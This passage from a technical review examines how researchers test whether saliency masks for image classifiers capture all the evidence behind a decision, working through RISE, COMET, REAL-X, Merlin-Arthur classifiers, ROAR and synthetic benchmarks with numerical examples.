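Some purposes require finding the evidence available to any classifier. Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, apply a similar method to encryption hardware, whose power use can reveal secret keys. They train a classifier to predict the secret data from power measurements while a second component adds noise to make it fail. The total noise is limited, so the second component concentrates it on the most revealing moments. A chip designer has to block every leak an attacker could exploit, including redundant ones. Gammell and colleagues note that explanations of a single trained classifier tend to miss these redundant leaks.

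### Averaging thousands of random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, stays with one fixed classifier and combines random masks. It needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smoothing the edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and record the classifier's confidence.
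4. Repeat with N masks, M₁ to M_N, and give each pixel i the score

(1 / (N · E[M(i)])) · Σ_k f_c(x⊙M_k) · M_k(i),

where E[M(i)] is the average mask value at that pixel. Apart from the smoothing, as *Explaining by Removing* shows, this score is the classifier's average confidence when the pixel is visible.

The average can reveal evidence that a single optimised mask omits. For example, the "A or B" classifier has a confidence of 0.95 if at least one patch is visible and 0.05 otherwise. If each patch is one cell, A and B each score 0.95, because the confidence is 0.95 whenever either is visible. A background cell scores 0.725, because both patches are hidden in a quarter of the masks. If the two-of-three classifier has the same two confidence levels, A, B and C each score 0.725 and a background cell scores 0.5, so the map includes the third patch that most other methods leave out.

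The map doesn't show how the evidence combines. For the "A and B" classifier, each patch scores 0.5 and the background scores 0.275. This gap of 0.225 is the same as for "A or B".

The small gap helps explain why RISE missed many redundant copies in Danese and colleagues' tests. If any one of n copies is enough, the gap is 0.9/2ⁿ, or about 0.056 for four copies and 0.004 for eight. Slight differences in how the classifier responds to the background can then hide the evidence. Showing a smaller share of the cells would widen the gap for redundant copies, but it would make it harder to detect evidence that needs several patches together.

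Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Some maps still contained background noise, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones. For ResNet-50, RISE did better than the sliding patch on insertion (0.727 against 0.662, higher is better) and deletion (0.108 against 0.142, lower is better), though these scores don't measure coverage.

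RISE remains in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it with 4,000 masks as a control for methods that use a network's internal activity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, lists among RISE's limits the amount of computation it needs and its coarse resolution. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the seven cells in a row is 32 pixels across, and details much smaller than that blur into their surroundings.

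### Union, mean and median

Optimised masks can also be combined. Suppose a classifier can recognise a dog from either its head or its body, and a researcher runs a preservation method three times from different random starting points. Two runs mark the head and one marks the body. One of the head masks also includes a patch of grass by chance.

| Region | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Median | Union |
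|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Body | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The median acts as a majority vote, so it removes the grass but also the body, which alone was enough for the label. The union keeps both. The mean keeps more information, but any cut-off that includes the body also includes the grass, because each appeared in one run out of three. The number of runs that mark a region shows how often the optimiser selects it, and the optimiser may rarely select genuine evidence if something else has the same effect with fewer pixels.

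More runs sharpen the contrast. Suppose each run has a one-in-three chance of marking the body and a 5% chance of marking any given patch of grass, independently of the other runs. The table shows the chance that each region is in the combined mask.

| Combination | Body | Each patch of grass |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 3 runs | 26% | 0.7% |
| Union of 3 runs | 70% | 14% |
| Median of 15 runs | 9% | less than 0.1% |
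| Union of 15 runs | 99.8% | 54% |

With 15 runs, the median almost always omits the body, while the union covers more than half of the grass. Extra runs make the median more stable, but that stability does not measure coverage.

When comparing SEAMS with other methods, Trędowicz and colleagues take the median of three SEAMS masks at each pixel. This suits their aim of finding one compact sufficient region, but it would work poorly for finding all the evidence.

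Other researchers merge maps from different methods applied to the same classifier. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) rescales a coarse heat map from Grad-CAM and a finer one from DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) to run from 0 to 1, then takes either the average or the larger of the two values at each point. Taking the larger value is the heat-map equivalent of a union and has the same weakness. After rescaling, even a map of pure noise has a peak of 1, which the combined map will keep. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) notes that existing ways of merging maps can suppress relevant regions, and proposes accounting for where the maps agree and disagree.

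Disagreement between masks doesn't show whether a region is evidence, but testing the region on the classifier can help. In the example, the classifier returns the label "dog" when given only the body, but not when given only the grass. A researcher can therefore take the union of the masks and then test each disputed region alone, which removes the noise and keeps the body. As with a classifier-agnostic mask, regions that are evidence only in combination need a further test with other regions visible.

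None of these combinations can recover a region that no run marked. If keeping the head is always the easiest way to preserve the label, every run may mark only the head, and the union of a hundred runs would then omit the body. Random starting points may not vary the masks enough, since repeated SEAMS runs on the same network mostly marked the same pixels. Hiding the regions already found before starting the next run forces the optimiser to search elsewhere. If the classifier stays fixed, any region that then restores the label is evidence that this classifier can use.

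## Adversarial detectors that penalise evidence left outside the mask

Some researchers build the mask into the classifier instead of computing it after the classifier has made a decision. They train a selector network, which produces a mask from the whole image, together with a predictor network, which labels the image using only the part the mask keeps. This training does not require the mask to include all the useful evidence, so some models add a third network, a detector, which is trained to recognise the image from what the mask leaves out.

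### What the predictor receives

A binary mask keeps the content of hidden pixels from reaching the predictor, so all the image content the predictor used lies inside the mask, although the mask's outline can also reveal the label. A mask made for a classifier that received the full image may leave out some of the content that classifier used.

The guarantee doesn't cover useful evidence that the selector left out. Training for most of these models rewards correct predictions and penalises the number of selected pixels so, as with other preservation objectives, it favours a mask of only a dog's head if the head is enough to predict the label.

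The selector can also respond to evidence that it doesn't pass on. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. A normal level means a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin level to decide which of the two to pass on. The predictor could then infer the level from which one it received, so the mask would leave out troponin even though it affected every prediction. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a similar case where the selector hides a feature only when its value falls in a certain range, and the predictor treats the missing feature as evidence that the value is in that range.

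Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks that keep each pixel with a probability of 50%. These masks don't depend on the image, so the predictor can't learn anything from their shape. The selector learns to mark as few pixels as possible while still letting this predictor find the right label.

In tests on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs, REAL-X always selected the eleventh input, whose sign determined which of two formulas produced the label. L2X and INVASE, two earlier methods that train the selector and predictor together, selected it in 24.3% to 61.5% of cases. REAL-X also found at least 93.5% of the relevant inputs in each dataset, while the two earlier methods found at most 86.3%.

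These datasets test whether a method finds inputs that the label depends on, not whether it finds redundant ones. REAL-X's penalty on selected pixels still discourages it from selecting redundant evidence.

### COMET's three networks

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of completeness requires the masked-out image to reveal nothing about the true label, designed a model called COMET to meet it. Training works as follows:

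1. Train the detector to label complete images, then freeze it.
2. Use the selector to produce a soft mask, and make the masked-in and masked-out images with the dataset's average pixel value as the filler.
3. Run the predictor on the masked-in image and compute its cross-entropy, L_P. This is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the true label, so lower is better.
4. Run the detector on the masked-out image and compute its cross-entropy, L_D.
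5. Adjust the selector and the predictor to lower the total loss, then repeat from step 2 with other images.

The total loss is

L_P − a · L_D + b · max(average mask value − t, 0).

The minus sign lowers the selector's loss when the detector fails. The best settings were a = 5, b = 100 and t = 0.1, so a mask can cover up to a tenth of the image without penalty, and each further percentage point adds 1 to the loss.

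This loss can be lower when the mask includes redundant evidence. In the photograph with patches A and B, each patch covers a tenth of the picture. If the predictor and the detector both behave like the "A or B" classifier, marking A alone gives a loss of −0.21, because the detector still recognises the dog from B. Marking both lowers the loss to −4.93, so the selector should mark both.

The area penalty can reverse this preference. Suppose a third patch, C, is the same size and is also enough for the label by itself. Marking all three patches gives a loss of 5.07, while marking A alone still gives −0.21. The best mask therefore leaves out two of the three patches. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single area threshold is hard to apply to objects of different sizes. They also report that the model tended to include irrelevant background when it could choose the area.

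### Interlocking

The detector also addresses a training failure called interlocking. An untrained selector may mark the background, and the predictor then learns to use it. Marking the background now gives the selector a lower loss than marking the object, because the predictor has never learned to recognise the object.

Zhang and colleagues showed this on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. They trained predictors on either objects or backgrounds and measured each predictor's cross-entropy on both kinds of input.

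| Input | Predictor trained on objects | Predictor trained on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.0027 | 0.0298 |
| Background | 0.0320 | 0.0080 |

Suppose both networks start with the background, at a loss of 0.0080. If only the selector switches to the object, the loss rises to 0.0298. If only the predictor switches, it rises to 0.0320. Both would have to switch to reach the lowest loss, 0.0027.

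COMET trains its detector on complete images before the selector exists, so a bad selector can't distort its training. If the mask selects the background and leaves out the object, the detector can recognise the object in the rest of the image, which raises the selector's loss. With nine classes, hiding the object from the detector could raise L_D from about 0.05 to 2.20, the value for a uniform guess. With a = 5, that lowers the total loss by about 10.7, far more than the differences in the table.

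The 0.0080 casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the backgrounds contain only noise. If it is an average per image, the predictor typically gave the right class a probability of about 99% from the background alone. Either the predictor had memorised the photographs or the backgrounds revealed the class. If the backgrounds revealed it, a mask of the object alone would fail COMET's completeness condition.

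### The assumption behind the optimality proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible selector meets both of their conditions, sufficiency and completeness. The proof concerns the loss without the area penalty. It assumes that the predictor and the detector both return the true probability of each label given the image they receive. Under this assumption, L_P averages at least H(y | x), the uncertainty about the label given the whole image, and L_D averages at most H(y), the uncertainty with no image at all. Therefore

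L_P − a · L_D ≥ H(y | x) − a · H(y),

and a mask reaches this minimum only if it meets both conditions. A mask of the whole image also reaches it, which is why COMET needs the area penalty.

The assumption is reasonable for the predictor, which trains on masked-in images. The detector never trains on masked-out ones. Without the assumption, its average cross-entropy is

L_D = H(y | masked-out image) + D,

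where D measures the gap between the detector's probabilities and the true ones. The selector can raise L_D by hiding evidence, which increases the first term, or by making the detector wrong, which increases D. Since D has no upper limit, the proof's lower bound no longer holds.

The table shows three possible outputs for a masked-out photograph of a dog when there are nine classes. The last column gives the entropy of each output, which measures how evenly the detector spreads probability across the classes.

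| Detector's output | Probability of "dog" | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% "dog" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Equal for all nine classes | 0.11 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 95% "monkey" | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.30 |

A complete mask should produce the second output, but COMET's loss rewards the third more, by 5 × (6.91 − 2.20), or about 24, which is enough to offset the penalty on another 24% of the image's area. The masked-out image could still reveal the label, too. If hiding part of each dog always made the detector return "monkey", and hiding part of each monkey always made it return "fish", a new classifier could learn the pattern and recover the right labels.

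Stalder et al. and Żołna et al. used different forms of an entropy target, which removes this incentive. Entropy can't exceed 2.20 with nine classes, and a confident wrong answer scores no better than a confident right one. For text, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead caps the reward once the loss on the unselected words exceeds the loss on the selected ones by a fixed margin.

Neither limit guarantees that the mask captures all the evidence. A detector's output may be uncertain because the filler makes the image unfamiliar, even if half the dog is still visible. Like any fixed classifier, the detector may also fail to respond to some of the evidence, and the mask can then leave that evidence out.

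### How COMET performed

COMET labelled 94.3% of ImageNet-9 test photographs correctly, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 66.1% for REAL-X. On NICO++, which has 60 classes, it reached 56.5%, compared with 40.2% for ResNet-18. Model size alone doesn't explain the gain, since ResNet-34, which is larger than COMET's selector and predictor combined, reached only 91.1% on ImageNet-9.

High accuracy suggests that the masked-in images are sufficient, but COMET's masks are soft, so they can dim pixels without removing them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, object that a network may still use regions that look hidden to a person. At a mask value of 0.1, a pixel keeps a tenth of its contrast with the filler, and a network can learn to amplify that. Their own model uses binary masks over whole regions, because masking single pixels in an evenly spaced pattern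 can hide most of a picture with little effect on accuracy.

The test that came closest to measuring coverage used an8Flower, a set of artificial plant images in which the colour of either the flower or the stem determines the class. The score measures how well the mask matches that part of the plant, averaged over different cut-offs. COMET scored 72.5. The next best method, B-cos, a network designed to make its decisions easier to trace, scored 39.2, and Dabkowski and Gal's method scored 25.3. When Zhang and colleagues trained COMET on randomly assigned labels, it scored 5.8.

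A small piece of a red flower identifies the class as well as the whole flower does, yet COMET's masks matched most of the coloured part. This is good evidence that the masks can cover redundant evidence. However, the evidence was all in one place, so the test doesn't show whether COMET would find evidence in several separate regions.

An earlier method, DiET, did poorly on the same test, scoring 11.6. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), who introduced it in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, define the ideal mask as the smallest one that is both sufficient and complete in COMET's sense. But DiET searches only for the smallest mask that preserves the output. They prove that this recovers the ideal mask when the evidence is not redundant, whereas the coloured plants contain redundant evidence.

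Zhang and colleagues also removed the pixels with the highest mask values and ran COMET's predictor on the altered images. On ImageNet-9, accuracy fell to 10.6% with the top 5% of pixels removed and to 2.1% with the top 20% removed. They take this as a sign that the masks identify what matters to the predictor.

The 2.1% accuracy also shows that the edited images still contained information about the label. The test set has 450 photographs in each of nine classes, so a predictor whose output is unrelated to the label would be right about 11.1% of the time. The predictor could score so far below that only if its wrong answers depended on the true class, which means it was misled and not merely left without evidence. The information could have come from the visible pixels or from the outline of the removed region.

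Other results concern objects more than evidence. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the object's outline, COMET scored 76.4 on ImageNet-9, compared with 60.7 for Dabkowski and Gal's method. The score fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues removed the detector's influence by setting the parameter a to zero. They also trained two models on the same composite pictures, one with object labels and one with scene labels. In their examples, the masks marked the objects for the first model and the scenes for the second, so the masks do depend on the task.

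### Retraining the detector

A detector that keeps learning from masked-out images is harder to fool. *Adversarial Localization Network* (Fan, Zhao and Ermon, 2017) trained a masking network together with a classifier that learned to label the masked-out images. It divided each image into small regions of similar colour and hid or kept each region whole.

Their loss is the score of the classifier's top class minus the average score of the others, plus an area penalty. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when all the classes have the same score. Unlike COMET's loss, this one doesn't reward a confident wrong answer.

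Even with this loss, a frozen classifier was easy to fool. When Fan and colleagues trained only the masking network, it produced patterns that changed the classifier's output but made no sense to people. A higher area penalty didn't prevent this. When they trained the classifier too, they saw almost no such patterns. COMET may have the same weakness because its detector is frozen, although its selector must also keep the predictor accurate.

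Fan and colleagues didn't aim for masks that captured all the evidence. They adjusted the area penalty to keep the classifier's accuracy on masked-out images at around 10%, which gave the best results for locating objects. With 1,000 classes, guessing would give about 0.1%, so the masks left useful evidence outside.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of COMET with a detector trained on the masked-out images. This should bring the detector closer to the proof's assumption, but the match with object outlines fell from 76.4 to 71.4. Accuracy fell to 92.8% on ImageNet-9 and rose to 58.4% on NICO++. They think the detector started to fit noise in the masked-out images and became worse at recognising real evidence. A retrained detector is therefore a better check in theory, but only if its training succeeds.

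### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

An adversarial network can also select what the classifier sees instead of examining what is hidden from it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier called Arthur with two selectors. Merlin selects part of the image to make Arthur return the correct class, and Morgana selects part of it to make Arthur return a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which selector chose it, and Arthur can answer "Don't know!".

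Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from using a private code. If photographs of boats and islands all contain sea and sky, Merlin could send the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur would label them all correctly even though neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana can exploit this code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat, which Arthur would label an island. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur must stop accepting sea or sky as evidence, and Merlin must send something that does distinguish the classes.

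"Completeness" here means how often Arthur returns the correct class from Merlin's selection, measured on the class where Arthur does worst. This is a form of sufficiency, so a small selection that leaves out most of the evidence can still score 100%. "Completeness" has the same meaning in *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends the method from pixels to learned concepts. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur return a wrong class.

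Wäldchen and colleagues use the two measures to guarantee that Merlin's selections are informative. Let ε_c be the error rate with Merlin and ε_s the rate at which Morgana succeeds. If the two classes are equally common and the two selectors equally capable, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s).

Precision here is the probability that another image containing the selected part belongs to the same class. The number κ is high when parts that are spread across many images of one class are concentrated in a few images of the other. With both error rates at 5%, the guaranteed precision is 90% for κ = 1 but 71% for κ = 6. The formula sets no limit on how much evidence Merlin leaves out.

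Wäldchen and colleagues also consider models that, like COMET, give the unselected part of the input to a second classifier. They expect the best selection in such a model to capture more of the evidence than Merlin's, but they use film reviews to show that it can still fail. The four reviews below reproduce the problem.

| Review | Label | Selected words | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
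| The film was not bad | positive | The, bad | film was not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not good | negative | The, good | film was not |

Once the predictor has learned to treat "The" as a sign of negation, it can determine the label from the selected words every time. The words left out carry no information about the label, because each set of them occurs once with each label. The selection therefore meets both of COMET's conditions, yet it never includes "not", which reverses the meaning of two of the reviews. A length penalty wouldn't help, since selecting "not" in place of "The" uses the same number of words. Wäldchen and colleagues consider such cases more likely in text than in images but don't claim they are common in practice.

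### Whose evidence the mask covers

Spatial Attention Noise Masking, a 2026 method by Formby and colleagues, uses no detector. It trains one classifier on both intact and masked-in images, together with a network that produces the masks. The loss is lower when the classifier labels both versions of an image correctly and forms similar internal summaries of them. Formby and colleagues present the masks as sufficient but not complete.

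Their model labels both the intact image and the masked-in image, which can reveal some missing evidence. If the labels differ, something outside the mask probably affected the intact image's label, though there may be redundant evidence outside the mask even when they agree. When Formby and colleagues restored pixels in order of mask value, the classifier's confidence levelled off after about half were restored but rose slightly over the last 20%. In the individual images they examined, this late rise occurred mostly when the prediction was wrong, so the masks may miss more evidence when the classifier makes a mistake.

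In COMET, the answer depends on which network is considered. A binary mask would cover all the image content that reached the predictor, because the predictor would receive nothing else. The detector's output on the masked-out image is the only indication of whether the mask covers the evidence the detector can use, and the mask may omit evidence that the detector ignores.

Neither network is a classifier that a hospital already uses. A researcher could freeze the hospital's classifier and use it as the detector, which would force the selector to hide what that classifier responds to. The L_D term would then act as a deletion objective, but the selector could still lower the loss by making the classifier confidently wrong.

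In DiET, Bhalla and colleagues adjust a copy of an existing classifier so that hiding irrelevant pixels has little effect on it, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. The mask then explains the copy, which may use different evidence from the original even when their outputs are similar. In Żołna and colleagues' two-halves example, the original could use the left half and the copy the right. A mask covering everything the copy used would then miss all the evidence behind the original's decision.

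## Testing completeness by what remains outside the mask

Any evidence a mask misses lies outside the marked region, so researchers can test the mask by hiding that region and measuring how well a classifier still performs on the rest of the image. They can use the original classifier or train a new one, and the images can be ordinary photographs or artificial ones whose evidence the researchers chose.

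### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores along with RISE, as an alternative to comparing maps with human outlines. Both scores start from a ranking of the image's N pixels. If M_k is the mask that marks the k highest-ranked pixels, then

deletion = (1/N) · Σ_k f_c(x⊙(1−M_k) + b⊙M_k)

insertion = (1/N) · Σ_k f_c(x⊙M_k + b⊙(1−M_k)).

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Both are still used, for example in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, a November 2026 study of heat maps.

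The deletion score averages the classifier's probability over every mask size, so it can obscure how much evidence lies outside a particular mask. Suppose that with one heat map, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.20 once the top 5% of pixels are deleted, stays there until the last 5%, and then falls to 0.05. With a second map, the probability stays at 0.95 until 25% of the pixels are deleted, then falls to 0.05. The first map scores 0.23 and the second about 0.28, so the first is better, since lower scores are better. But deleting the first map's top 25% of pixels leaves enough evidence for a probability of 0.20, while deleting the second map's top 25% leaves none that this test can detect. The probability after deleting only the mask's pixels is therefore a better guide to omitted evidence than the average.

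Different maps also do well on the two scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps do better on insertion, because they reveal more secondary evidence early, while sharp maps do better on deletion. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of more than 15 methods by deletion score changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that rankings can differ widely between networks, datasets and tests.

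### Accuracy on masked-out images

A simpler test uses one mask per image. The researcher hides the marked region in every test image, runs the original classifier, and compares its accuracy with chance and with its accuracy on intact images.

High accuracy with the masked regions hidden is good evidence that the masks are incomplete, because the classifier is probably getting the label from something they leave visible. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that they are complete, because it shows only that the visible part isn't enough for the label by itself. For the "A and B" classifier, a mask that covers only A passes this test even though B is still visible.

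Accuracy can also collapse because the edited images look unlike the ones the classifier was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the edited photographs reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained much of the information about the label.

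### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fair test must retrain the network. They named their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the edited training images, and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.
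4. Train five networks in this way for each t, using values of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

ROAR has been used to compare 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs. Integrated gradients and the other basic methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image did far better.

If the new network's accuracy falls to the level of guessing, a network of this design has learned nothing about the label from the visible pixels. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' completeness condition, which concerns the data rather than one classifier. A mask can therefore fail ROAR even if it covers everything the original classifier used. In Żołna and colleagues' two-halves example, the new network would learn from the half that a correct mask left visible.

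Redundant evidence is a further difficulty. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop. But suppose an image has two patches, A and B, and either one is enough to reveal the label. The label stays recoverable until the end if a map ranks A first and B last, and also if it ranks both last. The accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether the map found one of the patches or neither.

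ROAR scores also depend heavily on the shape of the hidden region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random mask on photographs of birds. Neither kind of mask contains any information about the classifier.

| Share of image hidden | Accuracy, scattered pixels hidden | Accuracy, one rectangle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
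| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle can hide a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves most of its outline visible. Song and colleagues blurred existing heat maps, which makes the masks blockier but can't add information about the classifier. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

They also prove that a map can get a better score by losing all its information about the classifier. In a version of their example, the input is two independent coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. If a classifier mistakenly relies on the second coin, a correct map marks that coin and gets a poor score, because a new network can still learn the label from the first coin. A map that always marks the first coin gets the best possible score, whatever the classifier does.

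The position of the hidden region can also reveal the label. Li and colleagues, who define completeness as the share of predictive information covered, showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They hid 70% of each image in two ways. One version hid a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. The other hid the centre and a small area near the edge, whose position depended on the class.

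The original network was only 24% accurate on the first version and 29% on the second. After retraining, accuracy was 60% on the first (66% according to the figure's caption) but 88% on the second. Both versions hide most of the object, so the extra accuracy came from the position of the hidden area. ROAR would make the second set of masks appear to omit far more evidence than the first.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues blacked out only 5% of each training image, near the edge, at a position that again depended on the class. This left the objects almost untouched, yet the network trained on these images labelled only 32.2% of unedited test images correctly, compared with 88.7% for the original network. The new network had learned to use the black patch and largely ignored the object. Real masks may reveal much less about the class, but high accuracy after retraining doesn't by itself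 prove that a mask left evidence out.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can control where the evidence is by adding it to the images themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses six kinds of geometric shape, such as filled and empty triangles, pasted onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. The background doesn't predict the class, so a map that marks it is wrong. The test also assumes that the classifier's evidence matches the whole shape, which is less certain because one corner might be enough to recognise a triangle. A mask of that corner would then look incomplete even if it covered everything the classifier used.

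Li and colleagues show how easily a method can exploit knowledge of the planted evidence. They made two datasets from CIFAR-100. In one, each image contained a number in a black rectangle that gave the class. In the other, horizontal stripes encoded the class as a seven-digit binary number. They then adapted integrated gradients in two ways:

- "Rect" replaces the map with a single square at its weighted centre.
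- "Pooling" divides the map into seven horizontal bands and averages the scores within each band.

The score was the share of the map's total that fell on the planted feature. Rect and Pooling scored 0.92 and 0.93 on the datasets they were built for, while the two mismatched pairs scored 0.60 and 0.31. On ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, Rect was the worst of four methods in a removal test called ROAD. A good result on planted evidence may therefore depend on the size and shape of that evidence. The score also measures precision more than coverage, because a map that marks only part of the planted feature can still score 1.

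Planting evidence also makes the task easier. The network's accuracy was 70.4% on CIFAR-100 but 99.4% on the version with planted numbers. Grad-CAM did better than integrated gradients on the ordinary photographs but worse on those with planted numbers.

### Removing the parts of a synthetic bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program that draws the birds can redraw one without a part, such as its beak, so the image has no gap to fill. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak isn't new to the network.

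To turn a heat map into a set of marked parts, P, the researchers add up the scores within each part and keep those above a threshold. They then calculate four measures, averaged over the test images:

- synthetic-data check: the largest value of |P ∩ S_i| / |S_i|, where the S_i are the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species;
- preservation check: 1 if the label stays the same when only the parts in P remain, otherwise 0;
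- deletion check: 1 if the label changes when the parts in P are gone, otherwise 0;
- distractibility: 1 − |P ∩ U| / |U|, where U contains every part or background object whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

The completeness score is the average of distractibility and the mean of the other three measures. Distractibility is included to penalise maps that mark everything.

Suppose either the beak and tail or the wings and feet are enough to identify a species. A mask of the beak and tail gets a perfect score on the synthetic-data check, which counts only the best-matching set. It also passes the preservation check. If the network can use either set, only the deletion check shows that the mask is incomplete, because the network can still identify the species from the wings and feet after the beak and tail are deleted.

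An incomplete mask can even get a better overall score than a complete one. Suppose an image shows a bird with five parts and no background objects, and a network recognises the bird from any two of the parts A, B and C. Removing any single part changes nothing, so all five parts belong to U.

| Parts marked | Mean of the first three checks | Distractibility | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
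| A and B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The mask that covers all the evidence scores lower, because the 5% rule treats each replaceable part as unimportant.

Such redundancy is likely in this dataset. The parts allow 2,592 combinations, from which Hesse and colleagues drew 50 at random. A bird without its tail matches eight other combinations, and the chance that at least one of them is among the other 49 species is about 14%. Most birds can therefore be identified without their tails, although a real network's score may still drop by more than 5%.

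Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE tended to be less complete. The researchers think this may be because these methods locate the birds' small parts poorly.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still follows this protocol, with thresholds from 1% to 50% of the map's total score. The protocol automatically selects the threshold that best balances completeness against distractibility, so each map is scored at its most favourable threshold. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) also tests maps by filling in or retexturing regions of the birds, and notes that this answers a different question from removing whole parts. For medicine, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *FunnyNodules*, offer a customisable synthetic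 dataset, which they regard as a supplement to studies with doctors.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They distinguish the features that determine the true label from those that influence the model, and base their reference scores on the model. The score of a part is

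g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j).

Two redundant parts both score zero when each is deleted alone, as with the sliding patch, so a map that correctly marks them would disagree with the "ground truth". *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which ranks 23 methods on ordinary photographs, also relies on single deletions.

### Removing everything above a threshold

Li and colleagues wanted a test that needed neither retraining nor planted evidence. Theirs keeps the original classifier and uses heat maps with scores from 0 to 1:

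1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the intact images, s₀.
2. Set a threshold t, starting at 0.9. In every image, hide all the pixels that score t or more, and fill the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels.
3. Measure the accuracy on the edited images, s_t, and record the drop, s₀ − s_t.
4. Lower t by 0.1 and repeat, down to 0.1.

At each threshold, a larger drop in accuracy after hiding the mask counts as greater completeness. This relies on the assumption that worse performance means less predictive information. If accuracy is lower after hiding mask M₁ than after hiding mask M₂, then less information remains outside M₁. The total information is the same in both cases, so M₁ must cover more of it.

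The argument supports only comparisons. A drop of 60 percentage points doesn't mean twice the coverage of a drop of 30, and no drop is large enough to show that a mask is complete. Li and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for fully trained networks, but it fails for the classifier described earlier, which needs either both A and B or both C and D.

Thresholds have an advantage over ranks because they take the size of the scores into account. Li and colleagues compare two maps of three features, [1, 2, 3] and [1, 1.1, 100]. Both maps rank the features in the same order, so their deletion and insertion scores are identical. But the first map shows the features as similar in importance, while the second shows the third feature as far more important than the others. If we divide each map by its highest score, a threshold of 0.5 hides two features under the first map and one under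 the second. A threshold of 0.3 hides all three under the first map and still only one under the second. If the first two features matter to the classifier, hiding the features selected by the first map lowers the classifier's score more.

To check the test, Li and colleagues created 1,000 examples with 200 random numbers each. The label was positive if the numbers added up to more than zero, and the classifier computed exactly this sum. The correct map is therefore known, with each number scored by its contribution to the label and negative contributions set to zero. They then made two faulty versions of this map, one with some scores removed and one with scores added to numbers that should have none.

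By definition, removing scores can lower only completeness, and adding them can lower only precision. The precision results fit this, but for completeness the paper's text gives the two changes the opposite way round, even though it also notes that the ranking reverses between the two measures, as the definitions require. The text probably swaps the names of the two changes. Alternatively, the measured drop may depart from the definition because the features with no score count against the label, so hiding some of them along with the marked ones makes the right label easier to keep.

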